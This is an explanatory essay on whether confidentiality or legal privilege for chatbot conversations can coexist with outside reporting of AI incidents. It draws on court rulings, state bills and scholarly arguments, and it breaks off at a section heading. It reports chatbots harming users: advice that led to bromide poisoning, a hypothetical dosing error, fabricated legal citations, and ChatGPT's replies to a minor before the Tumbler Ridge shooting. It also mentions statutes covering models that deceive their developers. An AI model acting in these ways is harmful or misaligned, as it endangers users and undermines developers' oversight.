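# Can confidentiality for chatbot users coexist with outside reporting of AI incidents?

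## What confidentiality protects and what outside oversight needs

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for advice they would once have sought from a doctor, a lawyer or a friend. The company that runs the chatbot (the provider) usually keeps a chat log, along with account details that tie it to a person. Some people want the law to give chat logs the kind of confidentiality that patients and legal clients have. Others want bodies outside the provider to learn more about what AI systems do, especially about incidents, in which a system harmed someone or nearly did. Much of that information is in the chat logs.

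In a hypothetical case, a woman with rheumatoid arthritis takes methotrexate, which patients with her condition take once a week. She has lost the leaflet, so she asks a chatbot how much to take and is told to take the weekly dose every day. Nine days later she is in hospital with a rapidly falling blood count, and she remembers the exchange poorly. The chat log would show whether the chatbot made the mistake or she mistyped the drug's name, and whether the answer came with a warning. But anyone who opens the log to check the dose can also read her questions about drinking while on the drug and a long passage about whether to leave her husband.

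In a comparable real case, doctors had to treat a patient without seeing his chatbot conversation. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. After consulting ChatGPT, he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, against a normal maximum of 7.3, and he spent three weeks in hospital. The doctors put a similar question to ChatGPT 3.5 and got an answer that included bromide but no specific health warning. Their test is decent evidence of what the chatbot could produce, but weak evidence of what this man read. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such events, lists the case without the conversation, which is its most important document.

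### Confidentiality, privilege and data protection

Confidentiality is a duty not to pass on information except as rules allow. Privilege is a rule of evidence that stops anyone from demanding or using certain communications in legal proceedings. Data protection law governs how organisations handle information about identifiable people, whether or not anyone confided it. People tend to confuse the three because a single medical or legal record can fall under more than one of them, but one can apply where another doesn't.

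Only the duty of confidentiality protects a dead patient's medical notes. The UK government's *Approval standards and guidelines* for the use of patient information states that this duty extends beyond death. St George's University Hospitals' *Confidentiality and Caldicott Principles* explains that UK data protection law applies only to living individuals. English law has no general doctor-patient privilege, so a judge can order the hospital to produce the notes.

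The duty of confidentiality binds a lawyer but not her client, who may repeat their conversation to anyone. If an opposing lawyer asks the client under oath what she told her own lawyer, only privilege lets her decline to answer. Vyas (2026), in *Confidentiality of AI Conversations*, describes someone who has no lawyer and has asked ChatGPT instead. The other side can ask at a deposition (questioning under oath before trial) whether she consulted it and, if she says yes, formally demand the conversations.

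Only data protection law covers a supermarket's record of what a loyalty-card holder buys. The customer told the shop nothing in confidence and no privilege applies to the record, but in Europe she can demand a copy of it and in many circumstances have the shop delete it.

The duties also differ in their exceptions. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information* (2016), which binds lawyers in that state, covers all information relating to a client's case, whatever its source. But a lawyer must reveal what is reasonably necessary to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm, and may reveal what a court orders. Privilege is much narrower, covering only certain communications, but it protects them even from a court. Roth and Wexler, in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, defend privilege for some chatbot exchanges while acknowledging that it keeps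 relevant information from judges, juries and police. A person can therefore want strict confidentiality for chat logs and still oppose a privilege, as the law professor Robbins does in *Against an AI Privilege*: "What AI users need is protection, not privilege."

In the invented case, the protection of the woman's words depends on who records them. Suppose she is American and tells a nurse how much she drinks. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, covers the hospital's note, though the International Center for Law & Economics points out in *AI Privilege* that even HIPAA permits disclosure under a court order. The same sentence typed to a consumer chatbot ordinarily falls outside HIPAA, because the chatbot company is neither a healthcare provider nor an insurer. Its protection comes mostly from the company's terms and settings, which vary a good deal. According to the New York City Bar Association's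 *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Privacy, and Privilege*, Anthropic may keep consumer users' chats for up to five years unless they opt out of training, while commercial customers can choose to have their inputs discarded immediately. A court can also override a deletion policy, as one did in May 2025 when it ordered OpenAI to preserve logs for a copyright case.

### Who wants the information, and whether they need a name

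Regulators mainly want to know what failed, how badly, and whether it will happen again. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites one proposal that incident reports include the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, who was affected, and the context. In the methotrexate case, that means the drug, the question, the answer, the model version and the outcome. The report doesn't need the woman's name, although a regulator might need a way to reach her through the provider, if only to avoid counting one overdose twice when the hospital and the provider both report it.

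It is less clear how much of the conversation a regulator needs, because that depends on what the report is for. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026), a study of security incidents in AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps, states that the precise goal of incident reporting remains undefined. A report might only document an event, or it might let someone reproduce it or serve as evidence in court. A few lines are enough to document an event, but reproducing it may take the whole conversation, since a chatbot's answer depends on everything that came before it. The passage about the husband could be part of the cause, for instance if it pushed the question about the dose so far back that the chatbot lost track of which drug she meant.

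Outside auditors check whether a provider does what the law or its own policy requires. They would ask whether the provider's filters flagged the woman's conversation, whether any staff looked at it, and whether the resulting report was complete. They have good reason to look beyond the conversations the filters caught. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. An auditor therefore wants to read a sample that the provider did not pick, but can read it without names. Much of the supporting material exists only inside the company. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes that developers include activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools in their reports, or keep them for investigators who ask.

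Researchers are interested in rates more than in any single overdose. They want to know how many people ask about doses, how often the answer is wrong, and which drugs and kinds of user are involved. They don't need names for any of that. But to learn how many wrong answers led to hospital treatment, somebody has to match chat logs to medical records, which requires some sort of identifier, even if it is only a code.

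Courts need to know users' identities in some cases but not in others. If the woman sues the provider, the log matters only because it is hers. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) reports a Washington Post review that found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years. In one, a teenager had sued four social media companies over his mental health, and the defence lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, the court did not need users' identities. Christakis's *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026) recounts that a federal court ordered the company in December 2025 to hand over twenty million conversations, nearly all from people uninvolved in the dispute. The demand soon grew to more than a hundred million, with identifying details removed.

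Police want a particular person, so a log without a name is of little use to them. They would have no interest in the methotrexate case unless the husband was the one who asked about the dose. Police can demand information from the provider. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments and police in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier, according to TechSpot. The provider can also contact police unasked, which is a police referral. Police also differ from the other recipients because they scrutinize the user, whereas outside oversight means scrutinizing the provider.

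Regulators, auditors and researchers can therefore do most of their work without knowing who the user is. But even without a name, a neighbour could easily recognise a 58-year-old with arthritis, a troubled marriage and a hospital admission in a known week. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on de-anonymisation attacks as a reason why privacy concerns remain after such measures. A lawyer may also demand the regulator's file, or police may ask a researcher for the data. De-identification, the removal or alteration of revealing details, does not stop these further requests. A use restriction might address them by letting a holder share information for one purpose while barring its use for another, such as prosecution. Neither measure helps much if the reports leak, and the experts whom Pustozerova and colleagues consulted raised concerns about both leaks and attacks on the reporting systems.

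### Whose secret is it?

People arguing about "confidentiality" in AI incidents often don't distinguish whom it protects. Subject protection is confidentiality for the person a record is about, in this case the woman in hospital. Reporter protection is confidentiality or immunity for the person who reports an incident. Commercial secrecy covers the provider's own information, such as how its safety filters work and how often they fail.

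Suppose the woman wants the whole log published and the provider refuses, citing user confidentiality. Subject protection exists for her benefit, and she has waived it, so the provider has to justify its refusal on grounds of commercial secrecy. It could argue that rivals would copy the design or that attackers would learn how to get round the filters. These are real reasons not to publish the details, but much weaker reasons to withhold them from a regulator who can keep them confidential.

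The opposite mix-up also happens, when the user's interest in privacy ends up shielding the provider. Robbins argues that this would be the main effect of a privilege for chatbot conversations. The International Center for Law & Economics makes the related point that it is hard to justify keeping chats from courts while the provider remains free to mine them for training or advertising.

Now suppose that an engineer at the provider had noticed the dosing error a month earlier and said nothing. Reporter protection exists for people in her position. Aviation is the usual model, and the World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) suggests that AI companies copy its confidential database, to which aviation staff can voluntarily report safety problems. The reasoning is that people who fear punishment keep quiet about mistakes. Vijayan, in *Practicing Just Culture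 in Biomedical Laboratories*, interviewed fifteen laboratory workers and five aviation workers and found the laboratory workers extremely reluctant to report safety incidents, for fear of blame and stigma. The sample is tiny, but the mechanism is plausible enough. It is a reason to withhold the engineer's name or stop her employer from punishing her. Neither step protects the patient, whom the report could still name. The interviews also don't show that users would tell a chatbot less if outsiders could read the logs. That needs separate evidence, because users deciding what to disclose face a different choice from employees deciding whether to report a mistake.

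### The law in December 2026, and four views

There is no general legal privilege for conversations with AI. US courts have disagreed about whether older protections for legal advice and trial preparation cover some chatbot exchanges, and those rulings concern only legal work. Duties to report AI incidents are in force or forthcoming. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, normally within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition. According to Sidhu and colleagues, that definition covers catastrophic risk, loss of control, theft of or tampering with a model's internals, and models that deceive their developers, so one patient's overdose falls outside it. The European Union's AI Act does count serious harm to a person's health as a "serious incident". Its reporting duty for high-risk systems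 has applied since 2 August 2026, though according to Pustozerova and colleagues, later amendments postponed the main requirements for such systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

Four views compete over how to fit confidentiality and oversight together, and each would treat the woman's log differently.

Supporters of a legal privilege would let the user keep her chat log out of court. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested an "AI privilege" in June 2025, writing that talking to an AI "should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor". Roth and Wexler argue more narrowly that existing law, properly read, already protects many exchanges in which people seek legal help. Opponents of a privilege, including Robbins, would restrict what the provider may do with the log but let a judge order its disclosure, with a protective order to limit who sees it.

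A third camp relies on engineering. If the chatbot runs inside a trusted execution environment (isolated hardware that processes data without letting the machine's operator read it) and the provider keeps no readable copy, the provider has nothing to hand over. Christakis describes a WhatsApp mode that works this way, launched by Meta in May 2026, and acknowledges that a provider that cannot see a conversation cannot step in to prevent harm. The woman's log would then survive only on her own phone, if at all.

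The remaining view is that it is a mistake to apply one rule to all outsiders. A regulator would get the drug, the dose and the chatbot's answer, but not the user's name. A court would get the log with her name on it if she sued, and the police would get nothing unless they had their own reason to request it.

Some of the disagreement is about values, but much of it is about facts and practice. The camps disagree about whether confidentiality makes people more candid with a chatbot, how much of a conversation an incident report has to contain, and whether auditors and researchers can study conversations without exposing the people in them. They also disagree about when, if ever, a provider that reads something alarming should call the police.

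## The case for a legal privilege for chatbot conversations

Altman suggested an AI privilege in June 2025, weeks after the order to preserve ChatGPT logs, but offered no detailed terms. In a later blog post, quoted in Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch*, he argued that society already gives special protection to talks with doctors and lawyers, and that "the same level of protection needs to apply to conversations with AI". He was referring to the sensitive questions and private concerns that people increasingly bring to chatbots, which go well beyond law and medicine. In a July 2025 interview quoted by Vyas, he said that young people use ChatGPT "like a therapist or life coach".

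Supporters argue that people get better help when they are candid. A patient who hides how much he drinks gets worse treatment, and a client who hides an awkward fact gets worse advice. Alexander Kolodin, a lawyer and Republican legislator who sponsored an AI privilege bill in Arizona, told a committee that people need to lay out all the facts, including things they did wrong without knowing it, as Sievers reported in *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can't keep pace* (2026).

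One objection to a privilege is that it hides evidence. Roth and Wexler describe two replies that scholars have given in defense of the lawyer's privilege. One is that the client would probably never have made the damaging statement without the privilege, so the court loses little evidence that it would otherwise have had. The other is that dignity justifies the loss, because a person in legal trouble should be able to talk to at least one person who is on their side.

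Both replies are weaker for chatbots. Some people already tell chatbots damaging things without any privilege. Roth and Wexler mention a suspect in the recent Florida shootings who asked ChatGPT how best to conceal the crime. When users would have talked anyway, a privilege takes away evidence that courts now get, and nobody can tell without data how many others hold back. The dignity reply depends on the listener being a person. A supporter could answer that many people have no one to confide in, and that a chatbot is the closest substitute they can afford.

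This argument from access is the stronger of the two. Vyas cites estimates that 92% of the substantial civil legal needs of low-income Americans go unmet, and that legal aid organisations can serve only about 30% of the people who come to them. In 2021, 42% of the civil cases filed in federal district courts involved someone without a lawyer. Criminal defendants are sometimes no better off. Public defenders in San Francisco have risked jail for contempt by refusing cases they had no time for, according to Roth and Wexler, and some people accused of minor offences decide whether to plead guilty without a lawyer.

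Roth and Wexler imagine such a defendant using a chatbot to weigh a plea offer, plan his questions for witnesses and draft an opening statement. If prosecutors can read these chats before trial, they learn his whole strategy, which they could not do if a lawyer had typed the same prompts. This is an argument about fairness, so it holds even if a privilege would not make anyone more candid. Roth and Wexler in fact expect litigants to keep using AI for their court papers whatever the courts decide about privilege.

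The access argument depends on the help being useful. Vyas recounts *Kruse v. Karlen*, a 2024 Missouri case in which a man without a lawyer filed an AI-assisted brief. Of its 24 case citations, 22 were fictitious, and the court ordered him to pay $10,000. Models have improved a great deal since then, and when lawyers have made the same mistake, their clients have not lost privilege.

The detailed legal arguments for protection are nearly all about legal help, and advocates have said much less about people who lack a therapist. Quartz cites a study by OpenAI and Harvard researchers in which 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships and "social-emotional issues". With hundreds of millions of users, that is still a lot of conversations.

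### What existing law already protects

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get legal help. It can also cover people who assist. In the leading case, *United States v. Kovel* (1961), which involved an accountant, the court asked whether the helper was "necessary, or at least highly useful" to the client's consultation with the lawyer. Some courts are stricter and require the helper to be nearly indispensable.

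Roth and Wexler think courts should apply the same test to chatbots. They stress that the client can choose the helper. One court protected a client's Farsi notes even though his son-in-law interpreted when he discussed them with his lawyer. By analogy, someone who uses a chatbot to organize a muddled story before meeting a lawyer might qualify, but someone who wants a second opinion on the lawyer's advice usually would not.

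This test doesn't help people who have no lawyer, because the helper has to be assisting a lawyer's client. They have to rely on the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit. The US Supreme Court recognised it in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), a case about a lawyer's notes from interviews with the survivors of a tugboat accident. The doctrine is meant to let each side prepare its case without the other seeing its work.

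The federal rule for civil cases protects work product at two levels. Ordinary work product, such as a summary of what a witness said, stays private unless the other side shows a substantial need for it and cannot get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. Opinion work product, such as a note that the witness seemed to be lying, has nearly absolute protection. The ordinary level covers material prepared "by or for another party or its representative", so a litigant's own notes seem to qualify. But the passage on opinions mentions only the party's attorney or other representative, and courts disagree about whether it also covers people who represent themselves.

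Even if read generously, the doctrine would not cover most chatbot use. It would not cover the woman's question about the methotrexate dose, because she was not preparing for a lawsuit. It might cover the passage about her husband if she was already preparing for a divorce case.

### Three rulings from early 2026

In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York gave what appeared to be the first American ruling on whether a user's conversations with a chatbot are privileged (Rakoff, 2026). Prosecutors had charged Bradley Heppner, a company executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. Once he knew he was the target of the investigation, Heppner used Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself. His lawyers had not suggested it, though he later shared the contents with them. FBI agents searched his home when he was arrested in November 2025 and took about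 31 documents recording the exchanges. The prosecutors then asked the judge to rule that they could read them.

Rakoff agreed with the prosecutors. He wrote that Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the claim to attorney-client privilege. He also found that the exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy told users that the company trained Claude on their data and might disclose it to third parties, including "governmental regulatory authorities". He thought it a closer question whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving any, but found that he had not. He suggested that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might have counted as something like an expert working for them.

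Rakoff rejected the work-product claim because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents did not reveal his lawyers' strategy. In Rakoff's view, the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking. Heppner also cited a federal criminal rule that shields documents a defendant makes for his own defence. Rakoff held that the rule limits only what a defendant must hand over before trial, so it did not cover these documents, which the FBI had taken under a search warrant.

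Rakoff's reasoning about confidentiality could matter a good deal for outside oversight. If users cannot expect confidentiality from a company that reserves the right to inform regulators, a law requiring incident reports might weaken every user's claim to privilege, even if no regulator ever sees that user's conversations.

On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, Patti (2026), a magistrate judge in Michigan, reached the opposite result on work product while handling pretrial disputes in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.*, an employment discrimination case. Sohyon Warner was representing herself after her relationship with her lawyers broke down, and the companies she was suing demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom* recounts her objection that she had used ChatGPT only to help draft text, and that her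 opponents "cannot discover what I think".

Patti refused the demand, ruling that it had come too late and that the material was at best marginally relevant. He also ruled that the material was work product, which a litigant without a lawyer may protect. Warner had not given up that protection by typing into ChatGPT, because a litigant loses it only by disclosing the material to an opponent or in a way likely to put it in an opponent's hands. Patti added that chatbots are "tools, not persons". In the same order, he protected the companies' preparations too, by letting them withhold two internal investigation reports.

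He also made Warner sign releases for the records of two therapists and a doctor. Her ChatGPT exchanges were therefore better protected from her opponents than her therapists' files were.

Dominguez Braswell (2026), a magistrate judge in Colorado, reached a similar view in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* Archie Morgan, who had no lawyer, was suing his former employer, V2X, for discrimination and retaliation, and he refused to tell the company which AI tool he was using. Dominguez Braswell held that the civil rule protects any party's preparations. She distinguished Heppner's case because it was criminal and because Heppner had lawyers but acted independently of them, whereas a person without a lawyer is both party and advocate.

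She also rejected the idea that users lose all privacy once a company holds their words. She pointed out that Google can access millions of people's emails, and she doubted that everyone with a Gmail account had forfeited confidentiality. In her view, chatbot conversations arguably deserve more privacy than email because designers build chatbots to invite disclosure.

Morgan did not get everything he wanted. Dominguez Braswell ordered him to name any AI tool he had used on V2X's confidential documents. She also barred both sides from uploading such documents to an AI service unless its contract prohibits the provider from training on them and from sharing them with third parties except as needed to provide the service. The clause has no exception for regulators. Read literally, it rules out a provider whose contract lets it include users' inputs in voluntary incident reports. It also rules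 out most free and cheap tools, and she acknowledged that this puts people without lawyers at a disadvantage.

The two pro-user rulings encourage supporters but are not very strong precedents. Patti had already rejected the companies' demand as untimely. Roth and Wexler note that the work-product discussion in Morgan's case was arguably unnecessary, since V2X had asked only for the tool's name. None of the three decisions binds other courts. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* describes a trend in civil cases towards protecting legal strategy, though people may still have to disclose that they used AI.

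Roth and Wexler argue that Rakoff misread both doctrines by treating the lack of a lawyer as decisive for privilege and by limiting work product to lawyers' material. Their reading of work product is stronger than his, at least in civil cases, where the rule expressly mentions parties. The law firm McGuireWoods, in *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026), also found that part of his ruling surprising. But Roth and Wexler concede that Heppner might have lost under their own test, because he might not have needed to use Claude in order to get his lawyers' help.

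A successful privilege claim would not have stopped the search either. Roth and Wexler cite *United States v. Kim*, in which a judge in June 2026 rejected a defendant's privilege-based challenge to a warrant for chatbot exchanges. Privilege can still limit what investigators read after a seizure, and courts sometimes appoint an outsider to sort the files before investigators see them.

Vyas proposes a narrower reform than a new privilege. Courts would treat both the thinking of people without lawyers and the chatbot's replies to them as opinion work product, which gets a higher level of protection. Courts would also follow a set procedure for handling this material. If it were disclosed anyway, judges could consider excluding it under Rule 403, which lets them keep out relevant evidence when the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. Vyas thinks these changes would be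 easier to achieve than extending attorney-client privilege, though she thinks extending it may also be advisable.

### What a new privilege would have to settle

Federal judges can create new privileges, as the Supreme Court did for psychotherapy in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). Arizona legislators tried to create one for AI conversations by statute. The one operative sentence of the Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2410* (2026) would make a communication with an AI privileged if it would have been privileged with a human professional. The House passed the bill 53 to 4 in February 2026, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2410* (2026). A Senate committee held it in March, and the legislative tracker BillTrack50 (2026) lists it as dead as of 14 June.

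Kolodin wanted the courts to work out the many unsettled details through case law. A privilege in the strict sense does not stop a provider from showing chat logs to an auditor it has hired or from reporting an incident voluntarily. But regulators also demand documents, and in the United States people can generally assert attorney-client privilege against those demands. The effect on oversight would therefore depend on how the privilege was drafted.

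Vyas's proposal covers only legal preparation by people without lawyers. It would keep those chats from the other side in court and would hardly affect regulators or auditors. Arizona's bill was much broader and would probably have covered the methotrexate conversation, because Arizona protects what patients tell doctors about a physical disorder. The log would then have stayed out of court unless the woman agreed to release it, and she could perhaps have resisted a regulator's demand for it.

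The provider could still report that a patient had overdosed on methotrexate, because privilege protects communications and not the underlying facts. The chatbot's wrong answer is harder to classify, since it is both part of the communication and the fact the regulator wants to know. A regulator might put the same question to the same model, but that would show only what the model can produce, not which answer the patient received. The doctors who tested ChatGPT in the bromide case faced the same limit.

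Peter Swire, a privacy scholar at Georgia Tech, told Quartz he could imagine a privilege for chatbots that clearly announce they are acting as a lawyer or doctor. He called this "a very different proposal" from treating every chat like a psychiatric session. Such a privilege would also make auditing easier, because the provider could label those sessions from the start. Nobody would have to read a log to find out whether it was privileged, and auditors could sample all other sessions freely.

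The client holds attorney-client privilege, and the lawyer cannot waive it. If only the user held an AI privilege, the provider could not use it for its own benefit. If the provider held it as well, it could cite user privacy to withhold a log from a regulator, an outside auditor or a court, even when the user wanted the log disclosed. Arizona's bill refers to "a person's communication", which suggests that the user holds the privilege, but the bill does not name a holder. Even if the user holds it, someone else must raise it for her when she doesn't know about the demand. That will often be the provider, but a careful statute would not leave the job to a provider that is itself under investigation.

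If users can waive the privilege, a user who sues the provider or complains to a regulator can release her own log, so the privilege would not block her lawsuit or a report about her case. But an auditor who wants to read ten thousand randomly chosen conversations cannot realistically get a waiver for each one. If the privilege applied to audits, it would end that kind of sampling unless the statute made an exception.

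Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a provider's report to a regulator destroys the user's privilege, which they could settle with one sentence in the statute. Roth and Wexler point out that the privilege generally survives when a lawyer reveals a client's secrets without authority. If lawmakers adopted that rule for chatbots, a regulator could receive the log while a court still could not. Rakoff's reasoning supports the opposite rule, because he treated the company's freedom to tell regulators as a point against the user.

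Attorney-client privilege does not cover a client who uses the lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. Roth and Wexler would keep that exception for chatbots, and are certain that the Florida suspect's prompts should remain available as evidence. Arizona's privilege for behavioural health professionals also has an exception for a clear and imminent danger to the client or others. The bill would probably have imported both exceptions, since it covered only conversations that would have been privileged with a human. These exceptions would give courts, and perhaps police, access to some logs. They would not help a regulator or an auditor investigate a dosing error, which involves no crime and no threat, so access for oversight would need its own exception.

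### Whom the advocates want to keep out

None of these advocates asks for protection against safety regulators or auditors. Altman warned about courts obtaining conversations, and Sievers reported that Kolodin's bill was meant to keep them out of court proceedings. Vyas worries about opposing lawyers in civil cases, and Roth and Wexler mostly about prosecutors. Their arguments wouldn't obviously support broader protection. It is clearly unfair to a defendant if the prosecutor obtains his strategy, but it isn't comparably unfair if an auditor reads a de-identified copy and doesn't pass it on.

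Altman's version is the least clear. Doctors and lawyers owe confidentiality both in and out of court, so giving chats "the same level of protection" could, taken literally, restrict what a provider tells a regulator. OpenAI also had an interest in such protection, since it was resisting a preservation order in a lawsuit against it. Swire told Quartz that companies always prefer rules that shield them from liability. That is a reason to scrutinize any bill a company supports, but not to reject the case for protecting people without lawyers.

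Most legislators have taken a different approach. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states this year. Many would require more disclosure, including reports about certain categories of what users say, according to the Forum's *The Chatbot Moment*. In Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026) would impose privacy and security duties on the companies that run chatbots, and a bill from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) would require privacy safeguards in the chatbots.

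## The case against a privilege

Robbins would also rather put duties on the company than give the user a privilege. He published his essay in November 2025, three months before the first American rulings on chatbot conversations. He starts from a principle the US Supreme Court has often repeated, that the public has a right to everyone's evidence. A privilege is an exception to that principle, so he thinks courts should create one only where secrecy is necessary to sustain a socially valuable human relationship. He doesn't think it is enough that huge numbers of people talk to chatbots, or that the conversations feel intimate.

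### Four missing elements

Robbins finds four elements in the privileges that American courts recognise: a trusting relationship between people, an enforceable duty on the listener to keep the conversation confidential, a conversation that serves the purpose the privilege protects, and a public benefit from secrecy that makes up for the lost evidence. He thinks conversations with chatbots lack all four.

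A lawyer or therapist holds a licence, owes duties to the client and can face discipline for breaching them. A chatbot can do some of the same work, but Robbins argues that the law protects relationships, not functions. He notes that a calculator does some of an accountant's work, yet nobody suggests a calculator privilege. His comparison with diaries is better because people confide in diaries, unlike calculators, and courts handle them with ordinary evidence rules and protective orders. It would be odd to give the same words stronger protection because someone typed them to a chatbot.

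The duty of confidentiality is missing because a provider makes its promises in terms of service that it can change and no licensing body enforces. The protected purpose is missing because people use the same chatbot for many purposes. Robbins doesn't think a "legal mode" or "therapy mode", similar to the one Swire suggested, would solve this, because he expects people to pick whichever label hides the most. He also thinks courts could not sort billions of mixed conversations by purpose. That overstates the work, since courts would need to classify only the conversations that somebody demanded.

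Robbins compares two Supreme Court cases to assess whether a privilege would serve the public interest. In *Jaffee*, the psychotherapy case, the Court could point to the fact that nearly all states recognized the privilege and to a clinical consensus that treatment depends on confidentiality. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC*, it refused to create a privilege for academic peer review. Robbins finds no record comparable to *Jaffee*'s for chatbots. People already tell sensitive things to services that have no privilege, so he calls the added benefit of one speculative.

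This argument is persuasive as advice to judges but less persuasive as advice to legislators, who can supply some of what is missing. A statute could impose an enforceable duty of confidentiality on providers, as Robbins himself proposes. It could also limit the privilege to defined services, such as crisis support, which would remove much of the need to sort conversations. No statute can make a chatbot a licensed professional, but that matters less if a privilege is meant to get people to speak freely. Robbins accepts that legislatures may experiment with narrow protections for therapeutic uses.

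His other main objection is that a privilege would benefit providers, who hold the logs and control the systems that produced them. With a privilege, he argues, a company could promise secrecy without building safeguards, sell its product as a "confidential therapist" and keep its design choices away from the courts. Agencies need access to model interactions to keep the systems safe, and a blanket privilege would deny them that data.

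He also worries that people would pass sensitive material through a chatbot so they could claim privilege over it. Under existing law, a client cannot make an old bank statement privileged by sending it to a lawyer, and the same rule could apply to chatbots.

### Confidentiality without a privilege

Robbins wants statutes rather than a privilege for the settings where people predictably reveal the most, such as mental-health self-help, crisis support and help after a sexual assault. The statutes would limit what providers collect, how long they keep it and what else they do with it. Providers would need a user's active consent before training on sensitive conversations. He would require public transparency reports, independent audits and remedies that users can enforce, to prevent what he calls "privacy theater". Regulators could also penalise a company that misleadingly described its chats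 as privileged or confidential.

When life and safety were at stake, outsiders could still obtain confidential material through a narrow process supervised by a judge. In ordinary lawsuits, judges would use redactions, protective orders and private review, in which the judge reads the material before deciding whether the other side may see it.

This would serve oversight much better than a blanket privilege, but the short default retention periods Robbins wants conflict with access by auditors and courts, who can't examine a log that the provider has deleted. If the provider erased chats after thirty days, the woman who took too much methotrexate would have to act within weeks of leaving hospital. A statute could require providers to keep conversations that they have flagged or that a user has complained about, but providers could still delete the logs of failures nobody noticed. Robbins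 sets no retention period and doesn't say who would apply for emergency access or how quickly a judge would have to respond.

His scheme also has a drawback for users. If the woman and her husband divorced, the husband's lawyer could ask for the log. A judge might redact the passage about leaving him, but her questions about drinking could be relevant to custody of their children. In that case, the husband would probably get to read those questions.

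### The Tumbler Ridge logs

Lawsuits already serve some of the functions of a regulator. A plaintiff can demand a company's internal records, and the public can read what the parties file unless a judge seals it. Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that 30 new suits against OpenAI concerned the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

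On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without alerting the police, and she then opened another. Survivors, victims' families and the province are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in California. Their complaints rely on her chat logs, which the defendants asked the court to seal.

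On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she found that the defendants had not shown specific, compelling reasons to override the public's usual access to court records. She called a blanket request "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already published many of the conversations.

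OpenAI's first argument for sealing was the continuing criminal investigation by the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Corley answered that neither the police nor any part of the provincial government had asked for sealing, and the province opposed it. OpenAI also cited British Columbia's privacy law, but Corley found the reference vague and noted that in more than a month no person or body in the province had claimed a privacy interest in the material.

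The remaining ground was the Stored Communications Act, the US law that limits when certain service providers may disclose users' communications. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that Corley found OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, or that OpenAI could not itself consent to the disclosure. The Act lets the intended recipient of a message consent to its release, and someone who types to ChatGPT is arguably writing to OpenAI. If that is right, the Act would do little to stop a provider from disclosing a chat it wanted to disclose.

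Corley held only that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act covers chatbots, leaving open whether it can. There is a good argument that it does. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, points out that for over twenty years courts have treated exchanges between a person's browser and a website as electronic communications, though no human is at the other end. She adds that a federal agent cited the Act when seeking a warrant for ChatGPT records, though she admits he may just have copied his usual template. The question matters beyond this case because, on her reading, the Act requires police to get a warrant for the contents of a chat.

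The judge allowed the parties to redact specific guidance on making explosives or other weapons, and references to third parties, whom the plaintiffs described as living people. She rejected the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. She wrote that ChatGPT's responses to a user who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems were a central issue in the cases. She has not yet ruled on the complete logs, which the province had attached to its complaint. The two sides must first discuss what to keep sealed and then file a joint motion.

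The order concerns what the public may read, since the plaintiffs already had the logs. A privilege could have kept the conversations out of the lawsuits altogether, unless an exception applied. That would have made it much harder to find out how the chatbot answered her, which the plaintiffs and OpenAI now dispute.

Courts, though, provide slow and incomplete oversight. They act after someone has been harmed and found a lawyer, and they examine the conversations that the plaintiff knows to ask for. An agency can open an investigation without waiting for a lawsuit. Lee (2026) writes in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* that British Columbia's privacy commissioner is reportedly seeking both the logs and OpenAI's records of its decision not to report the shooter. Robbins fears that a privilege would obstruct agencies of this kind.

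### Do companies use privacy as a shield?

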